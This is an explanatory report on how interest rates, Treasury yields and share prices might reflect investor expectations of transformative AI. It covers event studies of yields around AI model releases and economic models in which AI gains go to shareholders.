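The second set of tests used ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation that the firm Consensus Economics collected from professional forecasters in 89 countries. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, a country with expected GDP growth one percentage point higher had a 10-year real rate about 0.6 points higher. In the larger sample, where Chow and colleagues subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the difference was about 0.2 points. They trust changes over time more because these are less sensitive to errors in measuring each country's default risk. A one-point rise in expected growth was associated with a rise in real rates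 of about 0.5 points on average, and all the estimates were positive.

Expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in these changes, so most movements in real rates had other causes. The data also include no country with expected growth near 30%.

The estimates suggest that γ is about 0.5 instead of 1. If γ is 0.53 in the worked example, the 30-year yield is 2.1% with no chance of a jump, 2.4% with a 10% chance, 4.0% with a 50% chance and 9.5% if the jump is certain. The yield would still be noticeably higher if investors were confident of a boom, but the effect of a modest chance would be even harder to detect.

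Chow and colleagues also planned to use news about patents to help show that growth expectations cause higher interest rates, since such news can change expected growth for reasons unrelated to rates. The 2023 paper reported that new patents raised both growth and real rates, but it marked the analysis as in progress and gave no estimates. The abstract of a December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, states that higher long-term growth expectations cause higher real rates.

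Evidence on how people would respond to extinction risk comes from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But someone who dies early can still leave money to their children, so the results may not carry over to a risk that threatens everyone.

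### Why not use share prices

Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates because, in economic theory, transformative AI could either raise or lower share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom would raise both future profits and the rate investors use to discount them.

Which effect is larger depends on γ. Suppose impatience is 3%, profits grow as fast as consumption, and investors ignore risk. If γ is 2, the required return is 7% when growth is 2%, and a share costs 20 times next year's profit. If growth rises to 4%, the required return rises to 11% and the multiple falls to 14. If γ is 0.5, the same increase in growth doubles the multiple from 50 to 100. If γ is 1, the multiple stays at 33.

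Economists disagree about the size of γ. The bond estimates put it near 0.5, which would mean that faster growth raises share prices. But Chow and colleagues also cite a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a γ of about 10, which would mean that faster growth sharply lowers share prices. Interest rates rise with growth whenever γ is above zero, so this disagreement affects only how much they rise.

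Halperin told the podcast Justified Posteriors, in its episode *Basil Halperin*, that nobody runs a good long-term betting market on when advanced AI will arrive. Websites such as Metaculus collect forecasts but don't pay people for accuracy, whereas bond investors have large sums at stake.

### Whether investors are paying attention

The efficient market hypothesis could fail here if most investors have never thought seriously about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues reply that households do not need to think about it, as long as some investors in financial markets do and trade on their beliefs.

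How much those investors can move prices depends on how much money they have. Halperin describes market prices as roughly a wealth-weighted average of beliefs. If people with 2% of all wealth were certain of the jump in the worked example and everyone else ruled it out, the 30-year yield would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. AI researchers could therefore be right, and almost unanimous, in expecting transformative AI soon without visibly affecting bond yields.

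Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that interest rates would be a late indicator. He found it hard to imagine enough investors believing in 30% growth before other statistics made it obvious. Halperin answered that interest rates respond to expected growth, not current growth. He also pointed out that data centers and other capital take time to build, so rates could rise first.

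This disagreement is about how far ahead investors look, and the theory cannot settle it. If investors foresee a boom ten years in advance, rates would give a useful warning. If they wait for growth to reach 10% before reacting, the warning would come from the growth figures.

### How hard it is to profit from the mistake

If long-term yields are too low, investors who expect transformative AI can profit by borrowing long-term bonds, selling them, and buying them back after the price falls. In the worked example, the price of the 30-year bond would fall by 44% if the market's estimate of the chance of transformative AI rose from 10% to 50%. If such trades are attractive, investors should keep making them until yields rise to the right level.

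The traders don't have to wait for transformative AI to profit. They only need other investors to change their minds early enough for the profits to be worth spending. After transformative AI arrives, extra money would be worth little to them if they were already living through an enormous boom, and nothing if they were dead.

Waiting is risky, though. If yields fell by one percentage point for unrelated reasons, the price of the 30-year bond would rise by about 35%. The traders might then have to put up more money or close the position at a loss, even if they were right about AI. Investors who believe the market is wrong may therefore bet too little to correct it.

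Anyone who made this trade after the original essay has probably done well. If the 30-year real yield was 1.6% in May 2023 and 2.75% in March 2026, a bond that makes a single payment in 2053 lost about 23% of its value after inflation. But the gain is weak evidence about AI timelines, because yields rose for many reasons.

### New goods that keep money valuable

The formula assumes that extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can bring new kinds of goods as well as more of the same ones. A tenth television adds little to most people's lives, but a new drug that added ten healthy years would be worth saving for. If AI kept producing goods like that, an extra dollar could stay valuable to people however rich they became.

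Chow and colleagues accept that in the extreme case, which the economist Philip Trammell has modeled, a boom would not raise interest rates at all, though the prospect of extinction still would. A boom would also have little or no effect on rates if people cared only about how much they consume compared with others, because a boom that makes everyone richer leaves their relative positions unchanged.

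New goods would probably weaken the effect without removing it. If they cut γ from 1 to 0.1, 30% growth would require a real rate of only 4%. Past growth also brought new goods, from antibiotics to smartphones, and the evidence above still suggests that rates rise with expected growth. But AI might bring far more new goods than past growth did.

### Hopes of a boom mixed with fears of stagnation

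Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. If growth is uncertain but follows a bell curve around g, the formula becomes

real interest rate = ρ + δ + γ × g − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

The last term can hide a large chance of a boom. Suppose investors see a 25% chance that growth jumps to 30% after year 15 and a 75% chance that it stops completely. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is then priced at $41.31, a yield of 2.95%. That is slightly lower than the yield if growth were certain to stay at 2%, even though expected growth after year 15 is 7.5%.

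This happens because an extra dollar is most valuable in the scenario where people are poorest, which gives that scenario the most influence on the price. The risk of an AI disaster that left survivors would have the same effect, because people would want safe assets to live on afterward. That would lower yields, whereas the risk of extinction would raise them.

Seth Benzell, Fradkin's co-host, raised a related problem. AI might automate most jobs while some scarce human skill captured the gains, or savings from a growing Asian middle class might keep rates low. Halperin replied that the paper covers only the extreme cases of 30% growth or extinction. This answers the objection but narrows the forecast, since AI that automated 60% of jobs without explosive growth could arrive while interest rates stayed low. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in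 which rates fall even though growth reaches 11%.

### Why yields are high in 2026

The 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% on March 31, 2026, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. In July, long-term TIPS yields were still much higher than usual for recent decades, according to Axios' *What the rise in "real yields" says about markets* (2026).

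If AI caused the entire rise in yields from 1.6% in May 2023, and investors had ruled out transformative AI at the time, their new estimate in the worked example would be about 30%. If AI caused only a fifth of the rise and other factors caused the rest, the estimate would be about 7%.

Government deficits are one possible cause of higher rates, because governments that borrow more compete for the same savings. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used four models to estimate the natural rate of interest daily from bond prices. This is the real short-term rate that should prevail once temporary shocks have passed. By September 2025, it had risen on average 1.16 percentage points from its low in 2020 or 2021.

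They then added up the changes in the natural rate during the three days around each of 52 pieces of news about the federal budget, such as cost estimates for new laws and surprising election results. The changes totaled 0.23 points, a fifth of the rise. This is probably an overestimate because they chose the events generously, and the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The natural rate fell around Federal Reserve meetings and AI model releases, a pattern that Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, had also found in bond yields.

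Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest of the rise a puzzle. They suggest global changes, such as weaker trade and financial ties between countries, may be responsible. Their method would miss optimism about AI that spread gradually, through company earnings calls or people's experience at work, so it does not rule out an effect from AI.

Rogoff, in *Dollar Downgrade*, points to falling demand for long-term US government debt as another cause. Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, argues that people's memories of past inflation can move long-term real rates even when the natural rate stays the same.

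AI could also raise yields without investors expecting a transformation. Technology companies borrow heavily to build data centers, and Halperin thinks this borrowing is probably already pushing up rates. A Reuters column reports that the Institute of International Finance and Barclays both expect heavy AI investment to keep real rates higher than in the 2010s. Borrowing to build data centers raises rates even if the data centers later turn out to be unprofitable.

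Yields at different maturities allow a rough check on timing. In the podcast interview, Halperin gave real rates of about 1.8% over 10 years and 2.6% over 30 years. Together, these imply that investors expect to earn roughly 3% a year from year 10 to year 30. If they were sure of 30% growth throughout those 20 years, the formula implies they would demand about 31%.

Halperin concludes that markets do not expect explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next 20, although he thinks it is possible later. He attributes most of the rise in rates since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He also thinks rates are too blunt a measure to show whether investors expect 5% growth instead of 2% or 3%. Another percentage-point rise in long-term real rates would surprise and interest him, but he declined to say how much it would change his own forecast.

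In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, when output per hour grew 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7%. Klein thinks current real rates are too low even for another lasting boom of that kind, which would be far smaller than transformative AI.

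## Treasury yields around 30 AI model releases

Long-term interest rates depend on too many things for their level to show clearly what investors think about AI. An event study avoids part of this problem by comparing price changes around dated news with price changes at other times. Andrews and Farboodi, in a study updated in July 2026, did this for releases of new AI models. The standard theory implies that long-term yields should rise if a release makes an economic boom or human extinction seem more likely, but they found that yields fell.

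### The releases

The study covers the main models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released between November 2022 and December 2025. These four companies most often had models near the top of Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. There are 30 release dates, 16 of them in 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi chose US government bonds because their payments do not depend on how AI companies perform. The price of a safe bond changes only when investors discount future payments differently, whereas share prices also respond to expected profits. The study uses yields on ordinary Treasuries and on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS).

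Andrews and Farboodi measured yields over the 15 trading days (about three weeks) before and after each release, and also over 30 trading days. The windows begin before the release because some people learn about a model early. METR, which tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public.

### Separating overlapping releases

Companies released models so often in 2025 that every trading day of that year fell within 30 trading days of at least one release. On August 7, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. If yields fell by 0.05 percentage points that day, a simple average across releases would count the whole fall twice, once for each release.

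Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to reduce this double counting. It treats each day's change in yields as a sum of effects, one for every release whose window includes that day:

change in yield = effect for the day's distance from release A + effect for its distance from release B + … + other news

In the regression, the change in yields on August 7 is the sum of the "release day" effect from GPT-5, the "two days after" effect from Claude Opus 4.1, and the effects of any other nearby releases. The regression finds the daily effects that best fit the whole period. Their sum over the window is the total change around a typical release.

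This correction fully solves the problem only if yields respond to every release in the same way. Andrews and Farboodi accept that they may not, but consider an imperfect correction better than none.

### Testing against chance

Yields move every day for many reasons, so a fall around 30 dates could be luck. The first test ran the same regression on random trading days, with the same number in each calendar year as in the real list. Repeating this 5,000 times showed how often random dates produce a change as large as the real one. If 100 of the 5,000 random sets showed a larger fall, the p-value would be about 0.04, which is 2% doubled to allow for unusually large rises as well.

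This test assumes that companies release models at random times within a year, but one company's release may prompt its rivals to hurry. The time-shift test allows for such clustering by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole history of yields backward or forward by up to 199 trading days. It needs 199 trading days of data after the last release it includes, so it can use only 22 of the 30 releases and is less likely to detect a real effect. It also assumes that yields behaved in much the same way throughout the period.

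Andrews and Farboodi examined 12 bond series (seven Treasury maturities and five TIPS maturities), so some could look significant by luck. To correct for this, they compared the largest changes across all 12 with those in the random or shifted versions.

### What happened to yields

Yields showed no unusual movement until 10 to 15 trading days before a release, then fell and stayed lower for about six weeks after it. On average, the fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. A fall of that size raises the price of a 30-year bond that pays only at maturity by about 3%.

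Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether they suggested faster or slower AI progress than people had expected. They used a Metaculus question about when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and score well on several knowledge tests. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases, which they label "faster", and later around the other 13, which they label "slower".

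The table gives the p-values after the correction for multiple tests. A value below 0.05 is significant by the usual standard.

| Releases | Test | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 faster | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
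| 13 slower | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All | Rank correlation with forecasts | 0.003 | 0.441 |

For all releases together, the fall in yields is significant only in the short window and only when compared with random dates. Even that result is borderline, because testing two windows makes a chance finding more likely. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value corrects for this, which gives 0.078. The same correction gives 0.014 for the faster releases, a considerably stronger result.

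Yields did not change significantly around the slower releases. This alone does not prove that the two groups differ, because 13 noisy events could hide a modest fall. The rank correlation is a more direct test. It measures how well the ranking of releases by change in the forecast agrees with their ranking by change in yields. In the short window, the correlation was 0.5 to 0.6 for bonds of 10 to 20 years, with yields tending to fall most where the forecast moved earlier by the most. In the long window, the correlation was weak.

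Yields did not rise around the slower releases, though they should have if faster progress lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases may not have been bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose on average by 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 points around the slower ones. This evidence is thin, because the forecast was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise.

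### How the results changed between versions

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the study, covered 15 releases from five companies in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by about 0.12 percentage points at many maturities. For Treasuries of ten years or more, the p-values in the 15-day window were between 0.018 and 0.032, uncorrected for the number of bonds. The later version doubled the sample, added a turbulent year for bond markets and used a stricter test. The main finding still held, though only in the short window.

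The first version also included a result that fits less well with AI news as the cause. Yields moved by ordinary amounts around releases, but more often downward. Andrews and Farboodi had expected important news to cause large moves without favoring one direction.

Release dates are also ambiguous. Between the two versions, the date for xAI's Grok 1.5 moved from March 28 to May 15, 2024, and the date for Google's Gemini 2.0 moved from December 11, 2024 to January 30, 2025. This is probably because companies often announce a model weeks before everyone can use it. Each date moved by more than 30 trading days, so the original date now lies outside even the longer window. The correction for multiple tests does not account for choices like these.

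### Checks on other explanations

A few unusual dates could have produced the result. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1 came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into safe bonds. When Andrews and Farboodi left out any single date, the results barely changed. With two or three dates left out, yields still fell around the faster releases, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

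Other news may have coincided with the releases. The fall in yields around faster releases remained significant at longer maturities after Andrews and Farboodi adjusted for stock market volatility, the tone of news coverage and surprises in economic data. It was also larger than the changes around dates drawn from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions and reports on inflation, jobs and retail sales.

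Yields fell around the faster releases in the period through 2023, in 2024 and in 2025. They fell around the slower releases in some of these periods and rose in others. Each period contains only 7 to 16 releases, so this check has little statistical power.

Yields on corporate bonds also fell around faster releases, but the dollar and the cost of insuring against a US government default showed no strong pattern. Moves in the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price were close to those around random dates, apart from short periods early in the window.

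Share prices are too volatile for a small effect to stand out, which may be why Nvidia's showed no response, even though several of the AI companies use its chips and its shares should be sensitive to almost any news about AI. In the earlier example of a $100 share, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in investors' required return would raise the price by only about $2 if profit expectations stayed the same, and Nvidia's price often moves by about 2% in a day.

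### Open and closed models

The four companies' flagship models are closed, so customers can use them only on the company's terms. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone can download, modify and run it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed models with 23 open-weight models, using the regression method that Andrews and Farboodi later adopted. The open-weight models were mostly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and Google.

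From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 0.18 percentage points around closed models and rose by 0.13 points around open ones. The 0.30-point gap was highly significant. The rise around open models was less certain (p = 0.06), and in some checks Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general trend in yields. For both groups together, the change was close to zero.

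Capability and country of origin did not explain the difference between open and closed models, though open models tend to be less capable and Chinese companies make many of them. Splitting the releases by Arena score, by distance from the best model available, or by country of origin among the open models produced no comparable gap. Splitting them by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier also produced no comparable gap, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. One possible reason is that Björkegren's sample mixes open and closed models, and yields moved in opposite directions around the two kinds of release. Among closed models alone, yields fell more when forecasts moved earlier, but this estimate is extremely imprecise.

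Björkegren's result is a problem for the idea that yields fall because investors learn that AI is advancing. Open and closed models use similar technology, so news of progress in either should move yields in the same direction. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people, or that open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest. The release dates might also have coincided with unrelated movements in yields.

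Coincidence is hard to rule out because releases in the two groups sometimes fell within days of each other. OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS on August 5, 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so nearly the same days of bond trading count toward both groups. The regression can separate the two groups only by using other releases.

The timing of the fall in yields raises a similar doubt. In Björkegren's estimates, about 70% of the fall around closed models had happened by the day before the release. Leaks could explain this only if many bond investors learned about a model, and judged what it meant for the economy, one to two weeks before its release.

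Andrews and Farboodi tested a broader list by adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fell around releases where forecasts moved earlier, but the result was less statistically significant. They left out Alibaba and Mistral and split the results only by whether forecasts moved earlier or later, so this test does not settle whether open models have the opposite effect.

### What the fall would imply about investors' beliefs

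Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model to translate the fall in yields into beliefs. It focuses on forward rates, the yearly returns that today's bond prices imply for a later period, here beginning ten years from now. Based on the same logic as the interest rate formula in the previous section,

change in forward rate ≈ γ × change in expected growth + change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome

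An extreme outcome is either human extinction or such abundance that investments no longer matter, two cases that bond prices cannot tell apart.

The average release lowered the forward rate by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. If γ is 2 and only growth expectations changed, investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points. If only the chance of an extreme outcome changed, that chance fell by 0.098 points a year. Both could also have changed. The first version put the total effect at 0.21 points, about twice as large.

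Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, but Andrews and Farboodi conclude that it played little role. Uncertainty about AI's effect on growth compounds over time, so it would lower distant forward rates more than nearer ones. Forward rates from year 10 to year 20 instead all fell by about the same amount.

A change in the perceived chance of an extreme outcome cannot fully explain the price gains, because long-term Treasuries gained more than TIPS. Suppose investors lower the probability of extinction before a certain date from 10% to 9%. The chance that anyone will be alive to collect a payment on that date rises from 90% to 91%. A Treasury and a TIPS that both pay on that date therefore become about 1.1% more valuable, and the ratio of their prices stays the same. The larger gain in Treasuries suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

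Andrews and Farboodi doubt the model's figures because they are so large. Added up over 30 releases, they imply that expected yearly growth fell by 1.47 percentage points, most of a typical 2% rate, or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points. Unless other news raised that chance between releases, it must have started at 2.93% or more, which is about a one-in-four chance over a decade. Low real yields in 2022 make it hard to believe that investors thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, was that likely.

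The model also assumes that people can insure against every risk, so the whole economy behaves like one average consumer. But few people can insure against losing their jobs to AI, and bond buyers may have different prospects from owners of AI companies.

Yields rose over the period as a whole, so other news must have outweighed any effect of the releases. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the bond investment firm PIMCO, reports that from January 2023, the real interest rate that bond prices implied for a five-year period starting five years ahead rose by about one percentage point. The rate fell by a total of about one point on the 43 days when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released a significant model, so it rose by about two points on all other days combined. PIMCO reports no test of whether 43 random days could produce a similar fall.

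Some of the rise on other days may also come from AI. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), Meta, Oracle and other technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt markets by early June 2026. Analysts said AI infrastructure spending, inflation fears and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve contributed to a sell-off in May that pushed 30-year Treasury yields to their highest level since 2007. An event study of model releases would miss this effect, so even a reliable fall in yields around releases would not show that AI lowers them overall.

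The blog Marginal Revolution answered the question in the title of Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 version with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude nearly the opposite, arguing that investors take transformative AI seriously because news about AI moves the prices of assets not directly related to it. The two conclusions concern different questions, since a fall in yields could show that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy, but standard theory does not predict a fall if they increasingly expect explosive growth.

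For a forecaster, the direction of the yield changes matters more than their significance. Someone who treated rising yields as a sign of approaching transformative AI would have counted the releases that most impressed Metaculus forecasters as evidence against it. That could be a mistake, because yields can fall while expected growth rises if AI's gains go mainly to shareholders or to wealthy people who save them, or if faster growth makes government debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron favor the safer-debt explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), and found that the 10-year Treasury yield fell by 0.066 percentage points in the three days around 17 releases.

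## Models in which AI enriches shareholders and interest rates fall

The standard interest rate formula treats the economy as a single consumer who saves less when growth is about to speed up. By this formula, the fall in yields that Andrews and Farboodi found around the release of new AI models means that investors came to expect less growth. Several economists have since proposed other explanations. In most of them, AI makes the economy richer but the gains go to shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to gain little or even lose. Decoupling then holds interest rates down, and low yields are much weaker evidence against transformative AI.

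### Two groups with different prospects

Suppose workers consume 70 today and company owners consume 30. Over ten years, AI raises total consumption by half, but workers' consumption falls to 60 while owners' rises to 90. The table applies the standard formula to each group separately, with a risk aversion (γ) of 1 and no impatience. The last column shows the interest rate at which each group would want neither to save more nor to borrow.

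| | Consumption today | Consumption in ten years | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 70 | 60 | −1.5% |
| Owners | 30 | 90 | 11.6% |
| Whole economy | 100 | 150 | 4.1% |

Workers expect to be poorer, so they want to save even if they get back slightly less than they put in. Owners expect to be three times richer and would pay up to 11.6% annual interest to borrow against that wealth and spend some of it now. If the two groups could trade freely, workers would lend owners 15 today and receive 22.5 in ten years. Everyone's consumption would then grow by 50%, and the annual interest rate would be 4.1%, as the formula for the whole economy predicts.

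That trade requires owners to borrow against profits that may never arrive. If there is a one-in-four chance that AI changes nothing, the highest rate owners would pay drops from 11.6% to 7.2%, because they might have to repay the loan out of an unchanged income. Lenders may refuse for the same reason. If owners cannot borrow, workers have nobody to lend to, and the rate has to fall to −1.5% before workers stop trying to save more.

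Higher risk aversion widens the gap. With γ at 2, the formula for the whole economy gives 8.4%, but the rate that satisfies workers is −3.0%. In the standard theory, a higher γ makes interest rates rise more when people expect a boom. If workers set the rate and expect to be worse off, a higher γ instead pushes the rate further down, which makes it a more misleading signal of a boom.

### Displacement risk

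Buying shares in the companies that stand to gain would only partly protect workers from displacement risk, the risk that a new technology enriches newcomers at the expense of existing workers and firms. Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas pointed out in 2012 that much of the gain from innovation goes to people who have not yet started their companies, so nobody can buy a share of it in advance. In their model, investors accept lower returns on shares in fast-growing companies because those shares offer some protection against displacement.

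Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou and Noah Stoffman extended this idea in 2020. In their model, innovators cannot sell claims on ideas they have not yet had, so even shareholders miss part of the gains. Total consumption can therefore rise while the typical investor falls behind. The recent papers apply this reasoning to AI and differ mainly in what people buy to protect themselves.

### When threatened households buy bonds

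Caleb Maresca of New York University developed a version of the bond argument in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Andrews and Farboodi's description of the model, AI shifts wealth toward people who invest in risky assets. The investors whose demand sets the price of safe bonds either do not share in the gains or see the value of their work fall, so their consumption may fall even as total consumption rises.

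Under Maresca's baseline assumptions, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

If Maresca is right, long-term yields are almost useless as a test of whether investors expect transformative AI. Yields would be much the same either way, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

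The effect on share prices is ambiguous, because a higher equity premium makes investors discount future profits more heavily. Suppose the safe rate starts at 2% and profits grow in line with the economy. Before AI, investors require an 8% return on shares and expect 2% growth, so a share costs about 17 times next year's profit. Afterward, they require 20% and expect 11% growth, and the multiple falls to about 11. Share values could still rise relative to pay, but only if a larger share of income went to profits.

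The same mechanism could work without AI. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline in the Real Interest Rate*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, links the long fall in rates to the concentration of share ownership. As inequality grows, shareholders' consumption becomes more volatile, so they want more bonds as a precaution. Less stable wages make workers want more bonds too. If the paper is right, forecasters can explain low rates alongside decoupling without AI.

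### When they buy capital

A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion about rates in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, transformative AI replaces all human labor at once and raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI workers, and richer households control more of them.

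The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's wealth when AI arrives affects the number of AI workers it gets. At λ = 1, a household that is 10% richer than average gets 10% more AI workers. At λ = 2, it gets 21% more. At λ = 0, every household gets the same number.

Because households would receive AI workers in proportion to the capital they own, lending money instead of buying capital means giving up a chance at more of those workers. Suppose the average household owns $100 of capital and would receive AI workers worth $200 if transformative AI arrived. One more dollar of capital would then bring AI workers worth about $2. If the chance of arrival next year is 3%, the extra dollar of capital is worth about 6 cents more than its ordinary return. Nobody would lend that dollar unless the interest rate were roughly six percentage points above what capital earns.

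Maresca calculated interest rates from two sets of arrival dates, one based on estimates by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus predictions.

| Effect of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 (proportional) | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
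| 4 (strong) | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Expected growth alone (the λ = 0 row) barely changes the one-year rate, but adding a race for wealth more than triples it. Households initially save about 80% of output, and none gets ahead because all do the same. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

Maresca accepts that the savings figure is extreme and that the average household probably does not share the forecasters' beliefs. The predicted 30-year rates are more than four times the actual real rate. That gap could mean that there is no race, or that too few people expect transformative AI for one to start.

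In both of Maresca's models, households fear losing their wages to AI, and interest rates depend on how they can respond. Rates rise if every household can buy capital that brings control of AI, because households then prefer that capital to bonds. Rates fall if the households whose demand sets bond prices cannot share in the gains from AI. Most people own few shares or none, so they are probably more like the households in the second case.

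### When they buy AI shares

Households whose wages are threatened by AI might also buy shares in AI companies, which would pay off in the scenario where those wages fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) explores how this would affect share prices. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and a 1.5-page outline, and AI agents produced most of the rest. Chen acknowledges in the preface that a proposition about when households would block AI development is wrong as written, but the share price results do not rely on it.

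In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. If it happens, total consumption jumps by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so its own consumption falls by 25%. Listed AI companies go from paying 15% of all dividends to paying 32%. Their dividends more than triple, while those of other companies rise by 20%. Founders and early investors own much of the remaining AI wealth, and the public cannot buy it.

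With the risk aversion that Chen assumes (γ = 4), a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. AI shares pay off most when households most need the money, so investors pay more for them now.

| Yearly chance of a leap | Price / dividends, AI shares | Price / dividends, other shares | AI shares if one leap in five causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
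| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 |

Extinction lowers the price because insurance is worthless if nobody survives to collect it.

The price of AI shares can also rise without any change in the chance of a leap. In the table, doubling that chance from 0.5% to 1% raises the price from 15.5 to 26.5 times dividends. Solving Chen's equations with the chance held at 0.5%, but with households expecting a leap to reduce their consumption by 35% instead of 25%, gives a multiple of about 25. So the share price alone does not show whether investors think a leap is more likely or expect to lose more from it.

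If the government credibly promised to tax AI owners after a leap and give the money to households, people would have less need for AI shares as insurance, so the share prices could fall even if AI progress continued as before.

The model also implies lower interest rates, because households want safe assets as well as AI shares. The safe rate in the model is 12.8% with no chance of a leap and 10.4% with a 1% yearly chance. Both levels are unrealistically high, but the direction of the change matches the fall in yields around AI releases.

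This demand for insurance is probably too small to explain today's share prices, because the small minority who own most shares depend less on wages than other people do. A programmer with $20,000 in a retirement account has a good reason to buy AI shares but little effect on their price. Wealthy investors could still want the insurance if they expected AI to destroy the value of the other companies they own.

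### Owners who save their gains

Interest rates could also fall without workers becoming worse off, if AI's profits went to people who save most of what they receive. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, built a model of this kind. Workers own nothing and spend their wages, while owners value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. In the long run, the interest rate is

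interest rate = impatience / (1 + θ × owners' wealth)

where θ measures how much owners value being wealthy. With impatience at 4% and θ at 0.01, the rate is 2% when owners' wealth is 100 and 1% when it is 300.

In Caballero's model, AI raises owners' wealth by doing work that people used to do. Suppose workers receive two thirds of income before AI, and AI then does as much work as all the people combined. Companies also buy enough ordinary equipment to give each unit of labor, human or AI, 20% more to work with. Output rises to 2.1 times its old level and wages rise by 6%, but workers' share of income falls to one third. Caballero therefore predicts both decoupling and higher pay.

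The model has two stable outcomes, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. If investors had accurate expectations, the economy would never leave the first, because the returns along the way would not justify the investment needed to reach the second. A period of excessive optimism can move the economy to the second by raising share prices, which leads companies to build more data centers. This eventually makes owners rich enough to finance the data centers cheaply.

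Optimism fades as investors see that returns are no better than usual. The extra return they expect after t years is

initial extra return / (1 + h × t)

where h is how quickly they learn. If investors start out expecting 10 extra percentage points and h is 1, they expect only 2 after four years. If they start at 4 points and h is 0.1, they still expect 2.9. Moderate optimism that lasts can therefore finance more construction than wild optimism that soon collapses. If investors lose faith before companies have built enough, the economy slides back to its starting point.

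Share prices drop whether the boom ends in success or failure, because every stable outcome has the same price per unit of capital and any price above that level is temporary. The boom also looks the same at first in both cases, so high share prices are a poor guide to whether the transformation will happen. A crash would not settle the question either, because the data centers might remain and the economy might still move to the outcome with more AI.

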